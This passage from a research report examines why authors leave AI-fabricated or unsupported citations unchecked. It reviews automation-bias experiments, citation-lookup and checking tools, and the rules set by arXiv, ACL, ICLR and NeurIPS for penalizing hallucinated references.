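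Checking could also decline as people get used to a tool. Ding and colleagues expected participants to hover over fewer citations over the course of ten questions, but found no decline. This is weak evidence against complacency because the session took only about 17 minutes, and with about 19 hovers per question, the study could have missed even a fairly large drop.

Between a user's first and fourth queries on Asta, the rate of clicking on evidence in its ScholarQA tool rose by 27 percent, while the rate of opening papers from its other tool, PaperFinder, fell by 24 percent. Haddad and colleagues think ScholarQA's users were discovering that they could verify claims, while PaperFinder's users were finding enough information in the list of results. But PaperFinder's users might equally have been growing complacent. People who cared about evidence may also have been more likely to return for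 a fourth query, which would raise ScholarQA's click rate without anyone changing their habits.

### Time, effort and money

The experimental evidence on time pressure, an obvious explanation for unchecked references, is inconsistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong advice with or without time pressure. Even if deadlines reduce checking, the reduction is not necessarily a sign of complacency.

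The effort a correction takes seems to matter more consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they viewed AI favorably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If this carries over to citations, authors will check whether a source supports their claim much less often than they check whether it exists. They will also be tempted to leave in a false reference they find, since removing it means finding a real source or rewriting the sentence.

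Financial incentives help a little. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI advice was almost always wrong, and participants could answer "I don't know", but those who had the advice rarely did. In the third study, people without AI chose "I don't know" 32 percent of the time and got 28 percent of answers right. People with AI chose it 2 percent of the time and got 11 percent right.

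The team then offered other participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Those with access to AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 among those not offered the incentive. Their accuracy was also higher, at 16 percent compared with 11, but still lower than that of people without AI access.

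An author who needs a source for a sentence faces a similar choice. If a database search finds nothing, the author must drop the claim or leave it uncited, whereas a chatbot almost always supplies something to cite. The author also has much more to lose than 10 cents, but only if somebody notices the error. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody paid attention to the errors. Authors may reason the same way, since journals had acted on very few of the affected papers that Topaz's team found.

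### Whether expertise protects

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, but still follow it often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

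| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of the radiologists started with the same run of correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more careful if the system had failed early on.

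AI training does not fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those whose suggestions had no planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

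Other studies suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and given them tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real work, including all four that found no bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging experiment with only 20 residents, the residents' level of training also had a strong protective effect (an odds ratio of 0.09).

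Researchers citing work in their own field are more like these experts than like paid strangers, so they may check more than the participants in the two experiments on citations and trust. But being knowledgeable and alert does not guarantee that they will catch errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants missed errors in chatbot answers despite their background and despite knowing the purpose of the experiment.

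The medical results also apply imperfectly to citation checking because a radiologist has the mammogram on the screen, while an author usually has to find the cited paper. Expertise may help an author notice that a claim sounds wrong, but it isn't needed to check whether the cited paper exists.

### An experiment on reference lists

A short literature search found no controlled study of researchers building a reference list with AI. It also found none that tested who would catch false references planted in AI text, though such an experiment would not be especially hard to run.

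Experimenters could recruit published researchers and ask them to revise several short literature reviews in their own field, drafted by an AI tool that the experimenters control. In the practice rounds, half of the researchers would receive drafts with only real references, and the other half would receive drafts in which one in five references is fabricated. Both groups would learn after each round how many of their references were false, so everyone would know the tool's record. In the final round, everyone would revise a draft with 20 references, including one fabricated reference and two real papers that do not support the claims they are cited for. Software would record which sources each person opened and for how long, and the finished reviews would show which of the three bad citations remained.

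If complacency matters, the researchers whose tool had always been right will open fewer sources in the final round and more often leave the fabricated reference in. If both groups open equally few, an old habit of not checking is the more likely cause. A third group could receive the same references from a supposed colleague, with no mention of AI. If that group checked just as little, trust in machines specifically would have little to do with the lack of checking. Giving some people in each group an hour and others a whole day would test the effect of deadlines.

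The experimenters would have to tell participants that the study is about writing, because people who know it concerns false references will look for them. Afterwards, the experimenters would need to tell participants which references were planted so that none ended up in a real manuscript.

Suppose 50 percent of the researchers with the unreliable tool left the fabricated reference in, compared with 65 percent of those with the reliable one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the experimenters would need about 170 people in each group, nearly eight times as many as in the physician trial. Planting several fabricated references in each draft would reduce the number needed, but anyone who found one would distrust the tool and check the rest more carefully.

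## Whether tool design reduces unchecked citation

A tool can reduce the harm from unchecked references either by making fewer errors or by getting authors to check more. There is good evidence that designers can reduce errors in the details of a reference. The evidence on getting people to check is thinner and comes mostly from studies of members of the public.

### Fetching a reference instead of writing one

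A tool can avoid many errors by copying a reference from a database instead of having a language model write it. Retrieval-grounded tools do this for papers they find in a search. A lookup tool takes a particular paper's DOI and returns the record that the publisher deposited, in BibTeX or another format.

In their April 2026 study, Rao and Callison-Burch tested a lookup tool called clibib at two stages. In the first arrangement, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while writing a citation entry. Google's software did not allow this for Gemini. In the second, each model wrote an entry using only web search, a program then fetched the database record, and the model revised its entry to match. The table shows the percentage of fields that were correct.

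| Model | Web search only | Lookup while writing | Lookup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

Across the three models, looking up the record after writing an entry raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. In a list of 40 references, about nine would contain a mistake, down from about 20. This method also introduced errors into fewer of the fields the models had previously got right, 0.8 percent compared with 4.8 percent when they used the lookup tool while writing.

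Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to separating the search from the revision. But the later lookup also had an advantage, because it apparently took the paper's DOI or web address from the benchmark's own record, while a model using clibib during writing had to find it. The 78.3 percent is therefore closer to what authors can expect if they have already found the right paper.

An author who has found the right paper can export its record without a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a test in which Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers. With web search, 28.2 percent of its citation entries were perfect. When the records went from the database into the file without the model retyping them, 82.7 percent of the entries were perfect.

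Lookup helps much less when the model's entry describes the wrong paper. When GPT-5 and Claude used clibib while writing, they corrected 49 percent of missing fields but only 18 percent of fabricated ones. In the later lookup, the model was instructed to keep its own entry if the two titles did not match, on the assumption that the database had returned a different paper. If the model's entry was for the wrong paper, this rule preserved the mistake. Lookup fully corrected only two of the 14 entries in which a model had clearly substituted another work.

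Using the tool while writing raised GPT-5 and Claude's accuracy on recent papers only slightly, from 55.8 to 60.4 percent, and about one in seven lookups for those papers found no record.

### Errors from a "Cite" button

Lookup tools without AI can also spread errors. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix in 16 papers at three AI conferences, and OpenReview's "cite" button may be the source. Google Scholar counted 220 citations of that version.

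The wrong title was still appearing in October 2026, when *TreemapMix*, a paper on training image classifiers, cited it with a link to OpenReview. The reference also has asterisks after the first two authors' names. These look like footnote marks from an exported record, which would mean nobody cleaned up the entry after pasting it.

Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred from repeated misprints that authors had copied references from one another. A faulty button weakens that inference, because 16 authors could use it independently and make the same mistake, even if they had all read AugMix closely first. Some may still have copied the title from an earlier paper, as Xu and colleagues also suggest.

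Sakai and colleagues describe a wrong arXiv number that spread to hundreds of citations. They advise authors to take references from primary sources, such as arXiv or a conference's own archive, instead of Google Scholar. The advice is sensible, but an author who used OpenReview's button to get the AugMix reference was more or less following it, because OpenReview hosts the papers of the conference where AugMix appeared.

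The AugMix error does little harm, because a reader can still find the paper. Someone who pastes a record from a usually reliable database without reading it through takes a small risk, and calling that complacent would be harsh. A database error is also easier to fix than a chatbot's, because correcting one record fixes the title for everyone who exports it later.

### Showing the evidence beside the claim

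Authors might check more claims if they did not have to search a whole paper for the relevant passage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people often ignored links to sources but engaged more with evidence that opened inside the page.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested whether people check AI answers faster when shown passages from the source. They asked 162 US adults to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, and another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer.

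The group with passages took 33 seconds per answer, and the group with the PDF took 46. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 83 and 86 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Going by the published averages, people with passages caught about 81 percent of the wrong answers and people with the PDF about 74 percent, but those with passages also rejected more of the correct answers. People with the PDF did somewhat better on answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as those about its main finding.

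Passages save time with little loss of accuracy, at least on simple claims. The experiment does not show whether passages lead more people to check, because Irons and colleagues replaced participants who left most of the evidence unopened.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few such experiments with researchers. The tool, also called PaperTrail, breaks a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. At NASA, 26 researchers and engineers edited two AI-written texts about papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked to source passages.

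PaperTrail reduced participants' trust in the model but did not change how much they edited. Trust averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, and participants left roughly three-quarters of the AI's wording in place with either one. They also rated PaperTrail less usable, and some complained of clutter and slow responses.

More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each text. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Their situation resembles that of an author near a deadline, though the participants were working on unfamiliar papers and had nothing at stake.

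The amount of editing is a rough measure of checking, since someone can verify a sentence and rightly leave it unchanged. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the interface. Those who rushed may have been the most like authors who do not check their citations.

### Warnings, questions and delays

A tool could also mark the parts of its answer that most need checking. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers, but also made them reject correct answers more often.

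In one experiment, 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with confidence labels or percentages, some with sources, and some with neither. These indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answers were, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment did not record whether anyone checked the answers.

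A sign of high confidence could even discourage checking. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought it meant the AI had already verified the answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". A mark meaning "no record found" would be less ambiguous than a confidence score, but none of these experiments tested marks on individual references.

Other designs make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

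When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64 percent of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48 percent across the other three designs. Those designs raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8 to 27 percent, but people without AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time. The designs therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people had lost by using the AI. Participants found the three designs more complex, and the results did not differ significantly among them.

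For references, the closest equivalent to answering first would be to ask authors what evidence they need before the tool suggests sources. A delay makes less sense, because 30 seconds for each of 40 references adds up to 20 minutes, enough time for an author to look up at least ten of them.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested short questions as a way to reduce overreliance on AI in writing. Some of the 214 participants had to answer questions about the plan behind an AI's draft before they could review the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort, but participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful. Designers who choose between such features by asking users which they like may therefore pick the less effective one.

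### What a reference checker does before submission

Authors can also run a separate program on a finished manuscript. *citecheck* (2026) describes one that reads the files in a project folder, compares the references with several databases and proposes corrections. Another checker, CiteAudit, is free to use online. According to The Decoder, it processes ten references in 2.3 seconds and lets each user check 500 a day. In one sample report, it flagged two of 34 references, one for a mismatched arXiv number and one for a slightly different title.

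Tools like CiteAudit remove most of the effort of checking whether a cited work exists. CiteAudit extracts each reference's details and compares them with references it has already verified. If there is no match, it searches Google, reads the five most relevant results and compares them with the reference character by character. If the result is still unclear, it searches scholarly databases.

Xu and colleagues found that a 2025 NeurIPS paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. They could not find this work in any major database. CiteAudit should find no match at any step and report the reference as unverified. The author must then decide whether the work is fake or just missing from the databases. Because checkers also flag many real references, an author in a hurry may assume this is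 another false alarm.

A checker that looks only at titles would approve the reference to "Programming Is Hard", which pairs a real title with the wrong authors, while one that compares authors should flag it. A program could correct the names without anyone reading the paper, which would make the reference accurate but remove a clue that the citing author might never have opened it. A program that replaced a wholly invented reference with the most similar real paper could do more harm, since the author would then be citing a work they had never chosen. Asking the author to approve each replacement would help only if they opened the paper first.

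An existence checker will not catch a citation to a real paper that does not support the claim. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes papers and audits them. In one paper the system wrote, all nine references existed, though one had the wrong year. The system's citation auditor found that the paper described MentorNet, a machine-learning method, as selecting training examples on which the model makes small errors, when MentorNet learns how much weight to give each example. The auditor also found that the paper credited a survey with a way of dividing up the field that the survey does not use.

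Existence checks miss these errors, so the example is encouraging. But it comes from the system's developers, covers only one paper, and does not show how many unsupported citations the auditor missed.

*RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a manuscript's citations support its claims, whoever wrote the manuscript. The tool picks out claims, finds evidence in the cited works and labels each claim, for example as "Support" or "Not Supported". Eleven people tried it and rated it highly. They strongly agreed that they would recheck a "Not Supported" verdict, but were more cautious about accepting "Support" without review. These are stated intentions after a short trial, and people may become less cautious after seeing many correct verdicts.

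Peer reviewers also disagree about how much of this work to hand over to AI. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203. The reviewers wanted AI to have more or less independence depending on the type of citation and their own habits and background.

### Whether a green tick moves complacency to the checker

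An author who stops trusting the chatbot may start trusting the citation checker instead. Something similar reportedly happened with the *DARU* article, when two of its authors used ChatGPT, a poor checker, to check their references.

Relying on a good checker to confirm that references exist could be reasonable. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker missed only one of 33 problematic references, and few authors would do better by reading the list themselves. Badalova and Mayr advise users to manually check the references that a tool flags, but authors who follow that advice may never look at the ones it passes.

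Authors may take an existence checker's green tick to mean that a source supports the claim, when it shows only that the source exists. Suppose a paper has 100 references, of which one is fabricated and ten are real but do not support the claim. The checker can remove at most one of these 11 errors. If the ticks lead the author to read 40 of the sources instead of 50, about one more unsupported citation will get through, cancelling the checker's benefit.

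No study seems to have tested whether researchers read fewer sources after a checker approves their references. The closest evidence comes from another group in Irons and colleagues' experiment. This group saw an explanation instead of the article or its passages. The instructions attributed the explanation to "a different AI" that would check the answer and indicate whether it was correct.

These participants were the fastest, at 25 seconds per answer, but they accepted 86.5 percent of the answers when only about 70 percent were right. The averages imply that they caught about 40 percent of the wrong answers, roughly half the rate of the group with passages. An apparent second opinion also raised their trust in the AI that had produced the answers above that of the other groups.

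The result probably overstates the harm from a good checker. Irons and colleagues had instructed the second AI to justify each answer, so its explanations often supported wrong answers, though some contradicted them. This group also could not open the article and may have accepted bad explanations because they had nothing to compare them with, whereas an author who sees a checker's green tick can still open the source.

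Researchers could test whether tool design reduces unchecked citation by giving authors a draft with several unsupported citations. One group would see a green tick beside every real reference, another would see the words "record found, claim not checked", and a third would see no marks. Comparing how many sources each group opened would show whether ticks discourage reading and whether clearer wording prevents it.

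### How strong the evidence is for each design

Database lookup has the best evidence for reducing errors in references, but no design has yet been shown to make researchers check more of their sources.

| Design | Effect on errors in references | Effect on checking | Tested on researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Fewer wrong details; little help if the model has the wrong paper | Not tested | No, only on models |
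| Passages beside an answer | Not tested | Faster, with similar accuracy | No |
| Claims matched to evidence | Not tested | Less trust, but no more editing | Yes, 26 people |
| Confidence or source indicators | Not tested | Small changes in opinion; checking not measured | No |
| Answering first, waiting or asking for the AI's suggestion | Not tested | People followed wrong advice less often | No |
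| Questions about assumptions | Not tested | Less overreliance on drafts | Not specifically |
| Existence checkers | Catch many false references, with many false alarms | Not tested | No, only on reference lists |
| Support checkers | Found real errors in one published example | Not tested | Only opinions, from 11 people |

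## Whether journal, conference and repository rules reduce unchecked citation

In 2026, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its annual meeting because they cited works that do not exist. Screening and rejection like this keep some false references out of print. The rejections do not show that the rule made anyone check, since every one of these papers still cited a nonexistent work in its final version. No published study seems to have shown that a rule makes researchers check more of their references.

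### What the rules ask of authors

Nearly every rule starts by making authors responsible for whatever they submit. Two bodies that set standards for journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, have taken this position on AI-generated text since 2023. Both also ask authors to disclose that they used AI. In May 2026, Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section, reminded users that each author is responsible for everything in a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The 2026 handbook for NeurIPS (2026) mentions references specifically. Authors may use any tool they like, but hallucinated citations violate the conference's code of conduct. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, also allows AI assistance and holds authors responsible for any resulting misconduct, according to BestHub's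 *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*

Statements like these probably change little by themselves. Most of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed already held authors responsible for making sure references are genuine, and a complacent author can agree with the rule and still see no need to open a particular link.

Disclosure rules vary more. For 2026 submissions, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of a language model and said it would desk-reject (reject without full review) any paper that did not disclose extensive use. NeurIPS asks for a description only if the AI tool is an important or unusual part of the method, and exempts spell checkers and help with editing. The false reference in Topaz's commentary came from a tool asked only to polish the text, so an author who used a tool that way in a NeurIPS paper would not have had to disclose it.

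Even a full disclosure shows readers only that an author used AI. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that readers may think less of the work before they can judge whether the author verified the output. The penalty may depend on how much of the work the author says AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not mark papers down for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalized a statement that AI had done all the work. Disclosing the use of a chatbot to format references should therefore carry little risk, at least with an AI reviewer.

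A rule could instead ask authors to state that they opened every reference. That would at least remind them to do it, but *The Fluoroscopy Paradox* declared that its authors had verified everything their AI tool wrote, and its reference list still had to be corrected.

Some venues now punish false references directly.

| Venue | What triggers the penalty | Who confirms it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
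| arXiv | Clear evidence that authors did not check AI output | Chair of the subject section | One-year ban, with possible limits afterwards |
| ICLR 2026 | Hallucinated content, including references | Area chair or senior area chair | Desk rejection |
| ACL 2026 | Any citation of a nonexistent work | Program chairs and senior area chairs | Rejection, even after acceptance |

ACL applies its rule "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so its chairs only have to establish that the cited work does not exist. arXiv's moderators must also be satisfied that the reference came from unchecked AI output, which is harder to establish because people make bibliographic errors too. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told *Nature* that human and machine errors "can often overlap".

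### How arXiv's ban works

Dietterich announced the ban on the social network X on May 14, 2026. According to the announcement, as quoted by 404 Media, it applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors failed to check what a language model wrote. Examples include hallucinated references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

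A moderator who finds such evidence refers the case to a section chair, who must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, according to The Next Web. The author can appeal. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv had already been punishing breaches of its code of conduct, but until recently had no standard penalty for careless use of AI. It was publicizing the penalties to deter people.

Accounts differ on what happens after the year ends. Dietterich wrote that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must first accept any later submission, with no end date. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026) in July. The author can ask for reinstatement, and "in a number of cases" arXiv will want to see peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers. The blog 4gravitons (2026), which supports the ban, describes this stage as a kind of probation. Tay points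 out that Dietterich set out the policy in a thread on X instead of on a formal arXiv page, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

The peer-review condition is also a weak test of whether an author has started checking references. Most of the false references that Zhao and colleagues followed from preprints into journals remained after peer review, so an author could meet the condition with three more papers whose references they hadn't checked.

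### Whether the threat would make authors check

Dietterich justifies the ban by arguing that no part of a paper with unchecked AI output can be trusted, because authors who skipped such a simple check may have skipped harder ones. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills. "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms," she says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

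Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts in the same article that arXiv can enforce the ban widely. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they punished only a few offenders, the rest would have little reason to change. Zhao and colleagues' figures support the concern about workload. They imply that by August 2025 the share of arXiv papers with unmatched references was at least 3.7 percentage points higher than before chatbots, or about 1,100 more papers a month at 30,000 submissions. Computer science supplies around half of arXiv's papers, so its section chair alone might have to confirm more than 500 cases a month.

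The second part depends on what authors believe about their tools. Suppose an author takes 40 references from a chatbot that invents 2 percent of the references it gives. The list has a 55 percent chance of containing at least one fake, and checking it takes 40 minutes. If a ban would be as bad for the author as losing 200 hours of work, checking is worthwhile as long as arXiv punishes more than about 0.6 percent of papers with fake references. An author who knew these odds would therefore have reason to check even if enforcement were patchy.

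A complacent author does not know how likely a reference list is to contain a fake. If this author thinks the chance is only 1 in 1,000, then even if punishment for a fake were certain, the author would expect to lose 12 minutes on average, less than the 40 minutes that checking takes. A longer ban would do little to change this author's mind. Publicity might do more, because authors who read news stories about the ban also learn that chatbots invent references.

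Paper mills have different incentives, because their business depends on getting papers out and their customers bear the ban. A mill could run a free reference checker on every paper it sells and otherwise carry on as before. Abalkina may be right that the ban will catch careless mills, but mills that adapt would stop leaving faulty references as a clue.

### Co-authors and honest mistakes

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. This gives a supervisor a good reason to open a few of a student's references before adding a name to the paper. It may also punish someone who contributed only the statistics and had no idea that a colleague had used a chatbot. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be authors, and that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct. arXiv would not suspend thousands of physicists over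 one bad submission from a large collaboration. It would leave the main penalty to the collaboration, though it might suspend the person who submitted the paper.

That exception is sensible, but everyone in a team of five or ten can still be suspended, although they may have divided the work just as the physicists did. One solution would be for each paper to name the person who checked the references. The others could then rely on that person, who could no longer assume that somebody else had done it. arXiv could still suspend the whole team if nobody had checked the references.

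A made-up reference shows that nobody properly checked it in its final form, but the authors may still have done some checking. Topaz checked every citation and still submitted a fake one. Another author might check a title and be misled by a false entry on Google Scholar. Dietterich's conclusion that nothing in the paper can be trusted is much too strong for honest mistakes like these. It is far more convincing when 12 of 14 references do not exist, or when the authors have left a chatbot's message in the text.

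Appeals should help with honest mistakes if arXiv gives weight to evidence such as earlier drafts, search records or the false database entry. It would be simpler to let authors correct a single false reference and keep the ban for papers with several, or for repeat offenders. But someone who pasted in 40 references without reading them may also have only one fake, so some careless authors would avoid the ban.

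NeurIPS organizers have been more lenient about what a false reference means. After GPTZero published its list of fake references in accepted 2025 papers, the board told Fortune that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the entry. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, objects that this signals tolerance for "some amount of hallucinated evidence" and tempts authors to keep taking chances. A paper's experiments can be sound even if its reference list is not, but the board's reply gives authors little reason to spend 40 minutes checking the list. According to Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026), some academics go further, saying that they should not be liable at all for hallucinated content in their papers.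 If authors were not liable, nobody would be, since readers and reviewers mostly assume that the author has checked.

Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI reviewing company, raised a different objection, telling *Nature* that a banned researcher will carry on working and post the results elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host them. That is a fair defense of arXiv's decision, but the ban does not improve the literature as a whole if the same reference list appears on another server.

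### What moderators, reviewers and editors let through

Zhao and colleagues, who had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references in arXiv submissions passed moderation. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of references in rejected manuscripts were nonexistent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. If the two estimates cover the same period, rejected manuscripts contained about 6 percent of all submitted references but 21 percent of the nonexistent ones.

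Moderators achieved this without checking reference lists, which is not part of their job. They rejected papers that looked poor for other reasons, and those papers tended to have more fake references. A well-written paper with one fake reference would usually have passed.

Journals did little better with the preprints they accepted. Of the false references in the bioRxiv preprints that Zhao and colleagues traced, 85.3 percent remained in the published versions. Editors and reviewers cannot be credited with removing all the others, because authors often cut or replace references when they revise a paper.

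Corrections after publication are rarer still. Topaz's team found that about 45 of the 2,810 affected biomedical papers (1.6 percent) had been corrected or retracted. This may be partly because many of the papers were less than a year old and investigations take time. Journals also cannot correct a reference that nobody has reported. If the share stays low once publishers have the team's list, a lack of reports will no longer explain it.

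Zhao's data end in August 2025 and Topaz's in February 2026, both before arXiv announced its ban. These figures are therefore a baseline for the new rules and cannot show that the rules failed.

Asking reviewers to look for fabricated references is apparently not enough. NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, yet GPTZero later listed 53 accepted papers with fabricated references. The reviewers may have caught many others, but the conference has not said how many. ACL's reviewers found many nonexistent references in 2026, and the chairs rejected those submissions. The final check found more than 100 additional papers with such references.

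### Why screening is cheap and judging the flags is not

ACL ran its automatic check only after acceptance, when authors were no longer anonymous. By then, three or more people had probably reviewed each rejected paper, and some authors had booked travel. Checking at submission would have spared reviewers and authors most of this trouble. The ACL executive later decided that the affected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process, so the penalty for a sound paper with one bad reference is mainly delay.

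Computing costs are no obstacle to checking the references in every submission. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of scanning one conference's papers with RefChecker at about 4 cents each. At that price, arXiv could have scanned all 40,363 submissions it received in September 2026 for about $1,600.

Dealing with the results would take far more work. arXiv papers have about 30 references each, so September's submissions would have contained about 1.2 million. If a checker wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of them, as Shi and colleagues' tool did on real manuscripts, it would raise more than 42,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 3,500 hours, or 12 hours for each of arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that ICLR's automated check of its 2026 submissions also produced a significant share of false positives. ICLR's chairs were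 right to require human confirmation before rejecting any submission.

Checking flagged references looks much less burdensome if authors do it. The same error rate comes to about one false alarm per paper, which its author could resolve in five minutes by supplying a link or a scanned title page. Moderators would see only the references the author could not explain. Most researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey supported automatic checks at submission.

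This arrangement would remove many fake references, but authors would check only what the software flagged. Some might stop checking their references before submission because the server will do it for them. Readers would still benefit if the software is good, because the fakes it catches would never be posted. Citations of real papers that do not support the claim would still pass. ACL tells authors to confirm the "existence and relevance" of every source, but it rejected the 100 papers only because they cited sources that did not exist.

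arXiv already uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers. Sigurðsson says that the difficulty lies in testing new tools and putting them into service, especially since they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt. In October 2026, Dietterich said that arXiv was testing moderation methods based on language models but was far from deploying them, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026).

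### What the largest study of journal policies measured

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), published in *PNAS* in March 2026, He and Bu examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70 percent of the journals had adopted an AI policy, most often one requiring disclosure. He and Bu estimated how much AI-assisted writing the papers contained and found that it rose sharply in journals with and without a policy, with no significant difference in growth between the two groups.

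The result is a reason not to expect much from a published policy, but it is very little evidence about unchecked citation. Authors can have a chatbot rewrite every paragraph, disclose it and still open every reference, or they can write without AI and paste in a false one. Most of the policies did not forbid AI writing, so an increase in it does not necessarily mean that authors ignored them.

The comparison could also hide a real effect on writing. The journals receiving the most AI-written papers may have been the most likely to adopt a policy. AI writing would then have grown faster at those journals without one, so equal growth might mean that the policies slowed it. Authors also submit to different journals, and someone who learned the rules at one may follow them at another that has none.

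He and Bu's finding on disclosure is more damaging. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1 percent) explicitly disclosed AI use. Many of the authors had presumably used no AI, but even if only one in five had, the disclosure rate among them would be just 0.5 percent. The count excludes disclosures made on submission forms or in letters to the editor, which could raise the true rate considerably but would not be visible to readers.

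Disclosures of AI use are too rare for editors to use them to decide which reference lists need a closer look. In Bienz and colleagues' conference audit, none of the papers with false references included a disclosure that AI had been used for citations.

### What has happened since May 2026

arXiv did start enforcing the rule. It banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, 澎湃新闻 reports, citing *Nature*, but no count of the bans seems to be public. Without that number, nobody outside arXiv can work out an offender's chance of punishment, and authors can't either.

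The ban has not visibly reduced submissions to arXiv, which received about 30,000 a month from March to July and more than 40,000 in September. On October 1, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. According to Gault (2026), arXiv said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the total rose again in October, to 42,000.

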